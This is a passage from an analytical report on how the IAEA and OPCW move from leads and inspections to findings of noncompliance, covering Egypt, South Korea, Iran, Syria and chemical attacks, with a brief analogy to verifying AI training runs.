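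The publications gave staff something more specific to ask about. In *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay, 2015), Olli Heinonen, who later headed the safeguards department, recalls that the case began with a question about what types of material Egypt had. Inspectors had traditionally checked the quantity of material. A paper on dissolving irradiated uranium raises the question of type because a state can account for all the material it declared and still have failed to declare the material used in the experiment.

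On 21 September 2004 the IAEA's head of safeguards met the chairman of Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority to discuss what staff had found. Egypt had no Additional Protocol in force, but it agreed to a visit, and inspectors went to the nuclear centre at Inshas from 9 to 13 October. The two sides met again in Vienna in November, and more inspections and talks followed in January and February.

Most of what Egypt disclosed was old. Its first declaration, in 1982, left out imported and domestically produced material, including about 9 kilograms of thorium compounds. Egypt had imported fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10% and used some of them in undeclared experiments that dissolved the fuel, a step towards separating plutonium. In 1987 it tested its unfinished pilot plant with uranium produced in Egypt, but reported neither the tests nor the material. In 1997 it failed to tell the IAEA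 that it had decided to build a new facility for producing radioisotopes. Egypt had irradiated uranium and thorium in its reactors and dissolved them, but had not extracted any plutonium or uranium from them. Officials could not find the paperwork for some experiments before 1988.

The officials answering the questions may not have known all the answers. In 2004 the Atomic Energy Authority told the IAEA that it lacked the authority to control all nuclear material in the country. Goldschmidt calls this "an explanation but not an excuse", and notes that ElBaradei's report to the Board left it out. After October 2006 the Authority searched the whole country and found more unreported material, including items made of depleted uranium.

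Inspectors took environmental samples and samples of the material itself for laboratory analysis. When ElBaradei reported on 14 February 2005, the results were incomplete, but the IAEA's findings so far were consistent with Egypt's account. The Board adopted no resolution. Its chair endorsed the report when summing up the discussion, and ElBaradei never wrote another one on the case. Goldschmidt, then head of safeguards, had wanted to accuse Egypt officially of noncompliance, according to Heinonen.

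The open publications may even have helped Egypt at this stage. Findlay reports Goldschmidt's view that the Board saw little danger in the activities partly because open sources had revealed them. The Board's inference would have been reasonable, since governments seldom let their scientists publish parts of a secret weapons programme. If Goldschmidt was right about the Board's thinking, the papers that justified the questions also weakened the case for a finding of noncompliance. Goldschmidt rejected openness as a justification, along with the age of the work and the small quantities. His objection has some force, because a safeguards agreement requires a state to report its material whether or not its scientists write about it.

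Highly enriched uranium particles were later found at Inshas. After an IAEA official mentioned them at a conference, Egypt's ambassador wrote a letter accusing the IAEA of disclosing classified information and getting its facts wrong. In a memoir that Findlay cites, ElBaradei describes threatening to give the Board a detailed account of Egyptian incompetence unless the ambassador withdrew the letter. A conciliatory letter arrived within days. The threat settled the quarrel, but in November 2010 Heinonen wrote that the origin of the particles was still unresolved.

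### South Korea, 2004

In November 1997, swipe samples from hot cells at a research reactor in Seoul, South Korea, revealed two particles of depleted uranium with plutonium. The IAEA treated the result cautiously because the technique was new. It raised the matter in December 1999, but South Korea did not admit to separating any plutonium. A second set of samples confirmed the result in October 2003, and on 31 March 2004 the government wrote that scientists had done a separation experiment in the early 1980s. The dates come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004).

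The IAEA also wanted to see a laser laboratory in Daejeon. South Korea refused voluntary visits in December 2002 and April 2003. Its Additional Protocol took effect in February 2004, and inspectors visited the next month, but the government would not let them take samples until it had submitted its first declaration. In that declaration, submitted in August, the government disclosed that scientists had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. They had made only 200 milligrams, with an average enrichment of about 10% and a peak of 77%.

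Open-source information played a smaller part. In October 2004, after an enquiry based on such information, South Korea disclosed that it had run a chemical enrichment experiment from 1979 to 1981 with 700 grams of uranium oxide. The product was barely more enriched than natural uranium. Two weeks later, inspectors took swipe samples from the room where the experiment had reportedly taken place.

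On 26 November the Board's chair concluded that the failure to report these activities was a matter of "serious concern" (IAEA 2004). The chair added that the quantities "have not been significant" and welcomed South Korea's cooperation. As with Egypt, the Board adopted no resolution and did not report the case to the Security Council. South Korea had lobbied hard in Washington to avoid being grouped with Iran and North Korea. Goldschmidt thought the outcome was motivated at least partly by politics and set an unfortunate precedent.

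### How asking goes wrong

A vague question is easy to answer unhelpfully. The IAEA asked to visit the laser laboratory in Daejeon, saying it wanted to confirm the nature of the activities there. South Korea kept insisting, falsely, that its laser research used no nuclear material. The later open-source enquiry produced a date range, a quantity and a room where inspectors could take swipe samples. The comparison is imperfect because South Korea was by then cooperating and had a protocol in force, but a state will find it harder to deny an experiment in general terms when the IAEA already knows it took place.

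A precise question reveals what the verifier knows, so a guilty state can admit exactly that much and keep quiet about the rest. South Korea's August declaration covered the laser experiments but omitted some of its work on converting uranium to metal, which the IAEA discovered only through its own checks. The government said it had learned of the laser experiments only that June, so it may not have known about the omitted work either, and the IAEA could not have told from the declaration whether the omission was deliberate. A verifier might therefore describe the publication that prompted its question but withhold other information, such as a sample result, to check the answer against.

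Both countries managed to stall for years. Egypt took about two years to explain the hot-cell traces, and South Korea took more than four to admit the plutonium experiment. A 30-day deadline does little if missing it has no consequences. In South Korea the delay did less damage than it might have, because the particles in the hot cells had survived for 15 years before anyone swiped them, and laboratory analysis could still show that the experiment took place no later than 1982. But surviving traces may not show how much material was made. The laboratories that had made about 154 kilograms of uranium metal had been dismantled in 1994, and the IAEA could not confirm how much they had produced.

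Asking a question also warns a violator. Under the normal IAEA timetable, a state could have 30 days to answer a letter and another day's notice before inspectors came. A state that needed only a week to remove the evidence could finish before they arrived. Article 4.d allows the IAEA to skip the letter, but it usually still has to give a day's notice, and the inspectors still need a specific place to visit. In Syria, which a later section discusses, bulldozers had levelled the suspected site before the IAEA arrived.

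A state can also use the consultation procedure to accuse a rival. In June 2022, four months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia requested a formal consultative meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention about Ukrainian laboratories that had received money from the US Department of Defense. This was only the second such meeting, after one Cuba called in 1997 to accuse the United States of dropping crop pests from an aircraft.

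Russia had announced its conclusion before states met in Geneva in August and September. Since March its diplomats had been telling the Security Council that the laboratories belonged to a military biological programme, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, had replied that the UN was not aware of any such programme. In Geneva, Russia presented questions and documents, some of them public, including an American patent for releasing toxic mosquitoes from a drone. A patent is evidence that somebody described an invention, but it is very weak evidence that anyone built it, and even weaker evidence that anyone built it in Ukraine.

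The United States and Ukraine answered that the laboratories did public health work under a 2005 cooperation agreement. The meeting ended without consensus. In October Russia complained to the Security Council under Article VI and proposed that a commission of Council members investigate. On 2 November Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

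A question is a genuine request for clarification only if some answer would satisfy the state asking it, and it is hard to imagine what answer would have satisfied Russia in the middle of its war. But a state with a sincere suspicion would have had to use the same procedure, with no more success. The Convention has no inspectors who could have visited the laboratories, and it gives nobody the authority to declare a question answered. Under the chemical weapons and test-ban treaties, the Council can at least consider charging a state for an abusive inspection request. Under the test-ban treaty, it can also suspend that state's right to make another.

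## From inspection results to a finding of noncompliance

The IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of 35 governments, has the authority to decide that a state has failed to answer, whereas no body has that authority under the Biological Weapons Convention. As written, Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute sets out a nearly automatic chain from inspectors through the Director General and the Board to the UN Security Council, but in practice people use their judgement at every step. No rule specifies what evidence a finding needs.

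### How a case reaches the Board

According to Findlay, inspectors in the Secretariat, the IAEA's permanent staff, first try to settle a discrepancy with the plant's operator or national officials. If that fails, the head of the safeguards department decides whether the case is credible enough to take to the Director General, who can write to a minister or fly to the capital before telling the Board. The first report to the Board may be oral, and in Romania's case in 1992 no written report followed because the matter was already settled. Safeguards staff also give the governors technical briefings, which help the Director General judge how strong a conclusion the Board would accept before putting one in writing.

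Whether inspectors' findings are escalated depends on more than measurements. In 1993 inspectors' results differed from North Korea's declaration by 60 grams of nuclear material, though the IAEA normally counts a discrepancy only above 100 grams. Staff argued about whether to tell the Director General, Hans Blix. Olli Heinonen, then an inspector, thought they should, because they strongly suspected there was more undeclared material and North Korea had been evasive. They told Blix, and the Board found North Korea noncompliant that year.

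The governors have no agreed definition of noncompliance to apply. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines it as a violation of a safeguards agreement but doesn't specify how serious the violation must be. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, argues that it should mean a material breach, one that violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Under the Statute, noncompliance is reported to the Security Council, and a minor bookkeeping error is hardly serious enough for that. Carlson wants the IAEA and its members to agree on a common understanding. Findlay doubts that any wording would resolve the marginal cases and would rather leave the Board discretion. The Board used that discretion in the cases of Egypt and South Korea.

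The standard of proof is equally unsettled. Carlson notes that international fact-finders usually apply the balance of probabilities, which requires a breach to be more likely than not. A government that has seen a war start over false evidence might well want a threshold higher than 50%.

By Findlay's count, the Secretariat had reported eight states to the Board by 2015 for violating their safeguards agreements. The Board found six of them noncompliant (Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria) and made no finding against Egypt or South Korea. It has found no other state noncompliant since, but it made a new finding against Iran in June 2025. Syria's case was still on the agenda in September 2026, when the *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026) welcomed the country's cooperation.

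### The dispute over outside information

Safeguards agreements let the Board act on "relevant information" from the Director General, without limiting this to what inspectors collected. The Statute gives slight support to a narrower reading, because it assigns inspectors the job of "determining whether there is compliance". But inspectors no longer do that job alone. Under the IAEA's State-level concept, a team assesses each state as a whole instead of checking one facility at a time, using inspections, satellite images, open sources and intelligence from member states. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (GOV/2025/25), which set out the Secretariat's case against Iran in May 2025, based its assessment on "all safeguards-relevant information available to the Agency". The claim that findings rest only on verifier-collected evidence therefore misdescribes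 what the Board reads.

The Secretariat and its supporters defend this practice by citing the failure in Iraq before 1991. If the IAEA had to ignore credible information from elsewhere, a state could again limit the evidence against it by limiting what inspectors see. Supporters can add that the suspected state gets a chance to respond. In 2019, the IAEA gave Iran detailed information about the basis for its questions. The IAEA can also check different kinds of evidence against one another. A document that names a building is weak evidence by itself, and so is a trace of uranium with no known history, but a trace of uranium in the building the document names is hard to explain as coincidence.

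From 2012 Russia, Iran and other states warned that the State-level concept would let intelligence drive safeguards. Their case is serious because few governments can run spy satellites or agents abroad, and those few have enemies they may want to accuse. The suspected state usually can't question the source or examine the original. Two countries with identical nuclear programmes could get very different treatment because one of them has a hostile neighbour with a good intelligence service. The IAEA has also been given false material before, in the forged Niger documents.

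Iran made a version of this complaint in 2025, when its foreign ministry accused Israel of giving the IAEA false information for the May report, according to VOV World. Israel, which has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and began bombing Iran's nuclear sites thirteen days after the report, had too much at stake to be a neutral source, even if any information it provided was true.

IAEA staff have been cautious about drawing conclusions from outside information they cannot check. Inspectors have had no access to North Korea since 2009, and the IAEA's reports on the country now draw mostly on satellite images and open sources. After a private group that included the American scientist Siegfried Hecker visited a North Korean enrichment plant, IAEA staff interviewed Hecker and reviewed the group's account. In 2011, the Director General told member states that the IAEA could not confirm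 how the plant was set up or whether it was running.

This restraint is close to the tiered approach, but it is a staff habit that no rule requires. Politics also favors restraint, because governments already split over evidence from the IAEA's own inspectors. Findlay shows that support for noncompliance resolutions fell steadily from Iraq in 1991 to Syria in 2011. A case built only on a rival's intelligence would presumably get even fewer votes.

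### Iran, 2002 to 2005

The Iranian case began entirely with outside information. In 2002 American officials reportedly briefed the IAEA on secret nuclear work in Iran, and on 14 August an Iranian opposition group told a press conference in Washington that Iran was building undeclared facilities at Natanz and Arak. Member states had been passing on suspicions since the early 1990s. According to Findlay, the IAEA could act this time because the allegations were specific and public. Publicity probably helped because officials could cite the press conference to Iran without exposing a source.

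Mohamed ElBaradei, by then Director General, raised the allegations in September with Gholam Reza Aghazadeh, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. Aghazadeh agreed to a visit in October, but Iran put it off until late February 2003. During the visit, Iranian officials admitted that Natanz was an enrichment plant and that the Arak plant was for making heavy water, which some reactors use. Inspectors then collected the first evidence of their own. They verified that Iran had imported uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, without declaring it.

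The gas mattered more legally than the plants. Iran argued that it did not have to report Natanz until 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. This argument had some force because Iran, unlike every other state with such arrangements, had not accepted a stricter rule. The most dramatic part of the 2002 disclosures was therefore not clearly a breach. But Iran had no similar excuse for failing to report uranium that was already in the country, and inspectors established that breach on the ground.

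On 10 November 2003 ElBaradei reported, in GOV/2003/75, that Iran had concealed many aspects of its nuclear work and had breached its safeguards agreement. The United States wanted the Secretariat to call this "non-compliance", because the Statute requires the Board to report noncompliance to the Security Council. ElBaradei preferred "breach", to avoid prejudging the Board's decision. IAEA lawyers had advised that the two terms meant the same and that the Director General could use either. ElBaradei also reported that there was no evidence to date of a link between the undeclared work and a weapons programme. The American governor accused the IAEA of dismissing facts that its own investigation had uncovered.

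The Board took another 22 months to make a finding, mostly for political reasons. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, which twice agreed to suspend enrichment. The Board held back while each deal lasted. ElBaradei, who had failed to prevent the invasion of Iraq, also feared that too much pressure would drive Iran out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as had just happened with North Korea. The second deal collapsed in 2005 after Mahmoud Ahmadinejad won the presidency and Iran resumed converting uranium.

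On 24 September 2005 the Board declared, in GOV/2005/77, that Iran's "many failures and breaches" constituted noncompliance. Twenty-two members voted in favour, Venezuela voted against and 12 abstained. The Board did not report Iran to the Security Council until 2006, which is probably why Carlson dates the finding to that year.

By 2005 the IAEA was also looking into suspected weapons work, including studies of a missile re-entry vehicle. Iran objected that the IAEA's mandate covered only nuclear material. The Board did not have to settle that argument, because it could base the finding on undeclared uranium that inspectors had verified and omissions that Iran had largely admitted. Claims by outsiders had started the case, but the charge no longer depended on them by the time of the vote.

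### What uranium particles can show

Environmental sampling lets inspectors follow up an outsider's tip with evidence they can collect themselves. Machining, heating or converting uranium releases tiny particles, often only a few thousandths of a millimetre across, which lodge in cracks, dust and soil. Cleaning removes most of them, but a laboratory needs very few. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a clean cloth or collect soil, and analysts pick out individual particles and measure the proportions of uranium isotopes (atoms of uranium with different masses).

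The isotope proportions show what people have done to the uranium. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235. A higher share means that somebody enriched it, and a lower share means that it is depleted, usually as a leftover from enrichment. Uranium-236 is almost absent from ore but forms inside reactors, so a measurable amount shows that some of the uranium has been in a reactor. The chemical form of particles can also show that somebody processed them, even if their isotope proportions are natural. The IAEA calls such particles "anthropogenic", meaning they result from human activity.

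Inspectors can take several samples from the same spot, and the IAEA can send them to laboratories in different countries without telling the analysts where they came from. When the laboratories' results agree, a technician's mistake or a hostile government's interference is unlikely to explain them.

The motives of whoever supplied the tip then matter much less, because getting the right kinds of processed uranium into a warehouse's soil before inspectors arrive would be far harder than inventing a document about the warehouse. Still, particles show only that uranium was present, not how much there was or where it went. They can also arrive on contaminated equipment, as Egypt suggested about the particles found there.

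### Iran, 2018 to June 2025

Israel supplied the next allegations and made some of them public. In April 2018 its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented documents that Israeli agents had taken from an archive in Tehran. In September he told the UN General Assembly that Iran had a secret store of nuclear equipment and material at Turquzabad, on the edge of Tehran. From early November, IAEA analysts saw scraping and landscaping at the site in commercial satellite images. Inspectors took samples there in February 2019, and despite the scraping, laboratories found several kinds of processed uranium in them.

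That year the IAEA also sent Iran formal questions about possible undeclared material and activities. The questions eventually covered four places. Inspectors wanted to sample two more of them, Varamin and a site the IAEA calls "Marivan", but Iran refused access for months. On 19 June 2020 the Board called on Iran to cooperate (GOV/2020/34). In August inspectors took samples at Varamin, 16 years after most of its buildings were demolished. They found uranium there too.

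In February 2025 the IAEA described the state of the four cases in GOV/2025/10, which has the same title as the May report.

| Place | What the IAEA thinks happened there | What inspectors collected | Where the matter stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turquzabad | Storage of containers that held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both | Samples from 2019 with natural, slightly depleted and low-enriched uranium, some of it containing uranium-236 | Open; Iran denies any nuclear activity or storage |
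| Varamin | A pilot plant that processed uranium ore and converted uranium, 1999 to 2003 | Samples from 2020 with particles that fit uranium conversion | Open; Iran denies that the site needed declaring |
| "Marivan" | Explosive experiments in preparation for using neutron detectors | Samples from 2020 with depleted uranium | Closed in 2023, after Iran gave a possible explanation for the particles |
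| Lavisan-Shian | Drilling a disc of uranium metal to make flakes, then treating them chemically | No new samples, because earlier clearing and levelling had left nothing worth a visit | Closed in 2022, with the IAEA's assessment unchanged |

The IAEA thinks that containers from Varamin ended up at Turquzabad. But the work it describes at Varamin can't explain the enriched and depleted particles in the Turquzabad samples, so some of what passed through the warehouse presumably came from elsewhere. Iran wrote in 2023 that it had done everything it could to find out where the particles came from. It also stated that workers had dismantled all the containers on site, whereas the IAEA believes that some were taken away intact in 2018 to an unknown destination.

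Lavisan-Shian is the hardest case for the view that only inspectors' evidence counts. Inspectors visited in 2004, after the site had been bulldozed, and in 2021 the IAEA decided that another visit would have no value. It nevertheless described a specific operation on a specific object, which wipe samples from a levelled site could hardly have revealed. The details must have come largely from other information, probably documents. In May 2025 the Director General, now Rafael Grossi, still listed Lavisan-Shian among three places where Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities, and the Board repeated this conclusion in the preamble to its resolution.

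A fifth issue arose from inspectors' own measurements, without informants. In 2022 they checked old uranium waste and metal from a Tehran laboratory as Iran dissolved it, and the amount did not match Iran's declaration. Iran corrected its accounts in 2024. The IAEA then calculated that more uranium was missing from experiments at the laboratory between 1995 and 2000 than measurement error could explain. Iran replied that the calculation was "not correct".

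On 21 November 2024, after three more resolutions had failed to get satisfactory answers, the Board requested a comprehensive assessment in GOV/2024/68. Grossi submitted it on 31 May 2025, and on 12 June the Board found Iran noncompliant in GOV/2025/38. Chronicle India's *IAEA Finds Iran in Non-Compliance with Nuclear Obligations* gives the vote as 19 in favour, 3 against (Russia, China and Burkina Faso) and 11 abstentions, with two members not voting. It was the first such finding against Iran in 20 years, according to Asia Business Daily's *IAEA Adopts Resolution on Iran's Failure to Fulfill Nuclear Inspection Obligations*.

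According to the IAEA's text of the resolution, the breach the Board named was Iran's failure since 2019 to provide "full and timely cooperation" over undeclared material and activities at several places, rather than the old uranium work. This wording made the charge much easier to prove, because IAEA staff know first-hand what they asked for and what Iran answered, and can show that the answers fell short without trusting an informant.

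When the Board listed what Iran still had to explain, it named the uranium particles that inspectors themselves had collected at two undeclared locations, and the whereabouts of the missing material or equipment. The IAEA was no longer pressing Iran about Lavisan-Shian, where it had no such samples. If the Board had relied on questions alone, critics would have a strong objection that outsiders could manufacture a breach, because an informant could supply a story, the IAEA could ask about it, and a state that could not disprove it would have failed to cooperate.

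The formal charge was therefore consistent with the tiered approach, but the reasoning around it was not. In the preamble, the Board also took up the Secretariat's conclusion, based on information of every kind, that the undeclared sites belonged to a structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. Without that background, unanswered letters about traces of 20-year-old uranium might have seemed too minor for a finding.

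Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna answered Grossi's report in its *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General*. It argued that there was no evidence that Iran had diverted anything to military purposes, and that this confirmed the programme was peaceful. The Board had found that the IAEA could not verify that no diversion had taken place, but it had not found that Iran diverted uranium to weapons. The next section examines the inability to verify as a separate ground for a finding of noncompliance.

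### Inspections since the finding

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the vote, and the United States joined the attack on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw its inspectors. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections. By November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, Grossi told the Board (IAEA 2025). On 20 November the Board asked in GOV/2025/71 for quarterly reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day.

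American and Israeli forces attacked again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped once more. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (GOV/2026/33, 2026), Grossi reported that inspectors had since visited only one of 22 declared facilities, the Bushehr nuclear power plant. They went there in early June and again from 12 to 15 September, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

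The IAEA now depends on outside information for most of what it knows about the bombed sites. In early February 2026, before the second round of attacks, its analysts saw in commercial satellite images that vehicles were regularly visiting the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. The IAEA asked to inspect the tunnels and check the material. Iran answered that the complex had been illegally attacked, and inspectors did not get in. The images justified a question, but they couldn't show what was in the tunnels or whether anyone had removed the uranium.

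The IAEA estimates that when the war began in June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it. They should normally check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not seen it for about 17 months. The IAEA also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that inspectors were due to visit the plant the next day, when the bombing began.

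On 10 June 2026 the Board adopted GOV/2026/40 by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. According to the IAEA's text, the Board regretted that Iran had done nothing to remedy its noncompliance. It did not decide when to send the Security Council the formal report that the Statute requires after a finding of noncompliance, a question it had also put off a year earlier. At the Board's November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

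Iran maintains that it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear facilities, and after two rounds of bombing this is more than a pretext. It has also complained to the IAEA about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. The offer may well produce new leads, some from people with a strong motive to make things up. As long as Iran keeps inspectors out, the IAEA cannot test those leads by taking samples.

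## When the site has been cleared or access is refused

The steps from lead to finding depend on inspectors eventually entering a place where some evidence remains. In Syria, inspectors twice had to work without that. A building that looked like a nuclear reactor was gone before the IAEA arrived, and chemical weapons inspectors could not enter several places where witnesses reported gas attacks. Investigating a finished AI training run would probably resemble these cases more than Egypt's or Iran's, because inspectors could no longer observe the run and the suspected developer would hold most of the records.

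### Dair Alzour, 2007 to 2011

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building at Dair Alzour, near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. Within seven weeks Syrian workers had removed much of the surviving equipment and demolished and buried the rest. That October the Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group in Washington, found the building in commercial satellite images and published them. The IAEA received detailed allegations only in April 2008, when the United States told it that the building was a nuclear reactor that North Korea had helped to build and that Syria had not yet loaded with fuel. The United States also released photographs of what American officials called the reactor vessel.

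Inspectors led by Olli Heinonen spent one day at the site, 23 June 2008. Findlay writes that a new building already stood there. Syria let the inspectors into every building on the site but would not show them the debris or any document supporting the claim that Israel had bombed a missile facility.

The team took environmental samples, which contained particles of processed natural uranium, graphite and stainless steel. Syria said the uranium came from the Israeli missiles, but the IAEA thought this improbable given the particles' shape and location. The graphite particles were too small to show whether the graphite was pure enough for a reactor, and the steel could have had other uses. The samples showed only that some nuclear activity had probably taken place, whereas in Iran sampling had given the IAEA its best evidence.

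Syria did not let inspectors return. It argued that Dair Alzour and three other suspected locations were military sites and therefore outside its safeguards obligations. The IAEA answered that Syria's safeguards agreement has no exemption for military sites and repeatedly offered arrangements to protect its secrets.

In May 2011 Yukiya Amano, ElBaradei's successor as Director General, gave the IAEA Board an assessment of the building. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (GOV/2011/30) describes how much staff had worked out from a distance. They measured the building in commercial images from 2001 to 2007 and found it similar to North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. In images from shortly after the bombing, supplied by two governments, they could make out a large central hall and what looked like a pond for spent fuel. The IAEA also obtained a radar image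 from the same period, which agreed with the governments' images as far as its resolution allowed. This was a useful check on images that those governments had chosen to hand over.

The plumbing may have been the best evidence. Before the bombing, pipes carried river water to the building and back to the river downstream, as a reactor's cooling system would. Syria said that the pumps at the site supplied a civilian water treatment plant about five kilometres away, but no pipe connected them to the plant until after the bombing, when Syria laid one and dug up parts of the return pipe. Syria also maintained that the area had too little electricity for a reactor. But during their one visit inspectors saw all the pumps running, and the pumps alone drew a significant fraction of the power that such a reactor would need.

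Syria's purchases raised further doubts. Its atomic energy commission had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at blocking radiation. Syria said the barite was for radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers listed its use as acid filtration. The commission also stopped the deliveries after the bombing.

The IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely a nuclear reactor" and that Syria should have declared it. It did not assess the three other locations. In a footnote, it added that absolute proof of compliance or noncompliance is impossible and that it has to draw "reasonable" inferences from all the information it has. Hibbs (2011) writes in *The IAEA and Syria* that the agency's technical experts were virtually certain, and that cautious lawyers added "very likely". Hibbs also writes that Amano first evaluated the American intelligence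 and then looked for public data to corroborate it. Open sources therefore helped support a conclusion about a breach, a role that the tiered approach reserves for inspectors' evidence.

### The vote of June 2011

The Board found Syria noncompliant on 9 June 2011. In the preamble to its resolution (GOV/2011/41; IAEA, 2011), the Board repeated that the building was "very likely" a reactor. In the decision itself, it left those words out and called "Syria's undeclared construction of a nuclear reactor" a breach. The Board was entitled to find a breach on the basis that the building was probably a reactor, but it didn't explain how probable this had to be.

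Seventeen members voted in favour, just under half of the 35. Russia, China, Azerbaijan, Ecuador, Pakistan and Venezuela voted against, 11 members abstained and Mongolia was absent. Crail's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN* gives the abstainers' reasons. Some diplomats thought that "very likely" was too weak for a referral to the Security Council, and some disliked the reliance on other states' intelligence. One called the legal basis "fragile" and added that any threat had ended with the Israeli attack. Russia similarly argued that a site that no longer existed could not endanger international peace. The Security Council took no action. Russia's argument supported that outcome but had no bearing on whether Syria had broken its agreement.

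The IAEA never requested a special inspection. ElBaradei saw "no obvious legal basis" for one, a view Findlay finds odd given the evidence of undeclared work. Amano didn't request one either, though the United States pressed for it. Bruno Pellaud, a former head of safeguards, told Crail that the refusal of a special inspection would have given the referral "much more substance". He was probably right, because the Board could then have cited an undisputed refusal as well as its conclusion about a building nobody could examine.

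Two days after Amano's report, Syria wrote that it was "ready to fully cooperate", without saying what it would let inspectors see. According to a senior Western official, Syrian representatives at a technical briefing a week later challenged the IAEA's assessment but offered no evidence for their own account. If a vague promise at that stage were enough to postpone a vote, a state could stall for years and then make such a promise whenever a vote was near.

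### What inspectors found in 2024 to 2026

In 2024 inspectors took samples at the three other locations. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reports that samples from one location contained processed uranium. President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and in June 2025 the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, promised the IAEA unrestricted access.

On 17 July 2026 Syria told the IAEA about an undeclared site. Inspectors went there in August and had to "tear down walls" to reach the material, Grossi told reporters (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Of this, 55 tonnes were fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste (Zappei, 2026, *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*). *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials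 to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) notes that American officials had described the material to the press as yellowcake, a much less processed form of uranium. Outsiders had identified the correct site but had apparently been wrong about what it held.

Excavation at Dair Alzour uncovered cooling equipment that the IAEA called "consistent with" a reactor's. The IAEA, which had earlier written "very likely" about the breach, was now "able to establish" that the former authorities had failed to report the reactor under construction, as well as a plant that made its fuel and a place that stored the fuel. IAEA chief Grossi described the reactor as "almost completed" and well suited to producing material for weapons, but cautioned that the old government's intentions "cannot be judged" (Murphy, 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*).

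The 2011 judgement was therefore right, which is some evidence for the method, though from only one case. Images and pipes were enough to identify the building, but not to show where the fuel was or how much Syria had. The IAEA did not see those 73 tonnes until almost 19 years after the bombing. Some questions remain open. Britain told the Board in September that it still expected to hear where the material came from (Farrey (2026), in *Syria*).

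### Chemical attacks that inspectors could not reach

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the Chemical Weapons Convention, had better evidence of what had happened in Syria but more trouble showing who was responsible. On 4 April 2017 people in Khan Shaykhun, a town outside government control, were dying of what looked like nerve gas. The OPCW judged a visit too dangerous, so its fact-finding mission went to a neighbouring country where hospitals were treating some of the casualties. The first members set out within 24 hours of the alert.

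In its report on the attack, the OPCW (2017) says it ranked evidence as primary, secondary or tertiary, partly by how many people had handled it before the team received it. The team attended autopsies and collected specimens from the living and the dead, keeping full custody of them. It called the results "incontrovertible evidence" that people had been exposed to sarin, a nerve agent, or something very like it. Environmental samples from the town came from other people, so the team could not vouch for where the samples had been.

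Witnesses also supplied photographs and videos. The team did no forensic analysis of the metadata, which can show when and on what device a file was made. Instead, it checked the recordings against testimony, hospital records and laboratory results. That may have been enough, since blood samples had already settled the main question. A verifier relying mostly on digital files would find it much harder to defend skipping the metadata analysis.

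Non-governmental organisations, including the White Helmets, a rescue service that worked in opposition areas, helped find the witnesses. The Syrian government put forward two of its own. Interviewers let people tell their story without interruption before asking follow-up questions. They interviewed two hospital patients only after tests confirmed that both had been exposed. These precautions reduce the risk of coaching, but organisations with a stake in the war still influenced whom the team met.

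Proof that a patient has inhaled sarin doesn't show where the exposure happened or who released the sarin. The team judged that the sarin was most likely released at a crater in a road, but had too little information to say firmly how it spread. Assigning blame was outside the team's mandate and fell to a joint UN-OPCW investigation. That investigation drew on open sources and tested several scenarios, including those that governments had proposed, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *OPCW UN JIM 7th Report* (2018). In October 2017 it held the Syrian government responsible. Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigation's mandate the next month, and in June 2018 the Convention's members voted to have the OPCW identify perpetrators itself.

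### "Reasonable grounds" and the decision of 2021

The OPCW's new investigation team began with three attacks that hit the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Syria had a duty to cooperate under the Convention and a Security Council resolution, but it refused the team access to the site, witnesses in the country and records. The team instead worked from the fact-finding mission's material, its own interviews, laboratory results, remnants of munitions and information from governments.

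In its first report, the OPCW (2020) concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian air force jets dropped sarin bombs on 24 and 30 March, and that a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on a hospital on 25 March. International fact-finding commissions commonly use this standard, which is met when reliable and consistent information would lead a careful person to believe that something happened. It is lower than the criminal court standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

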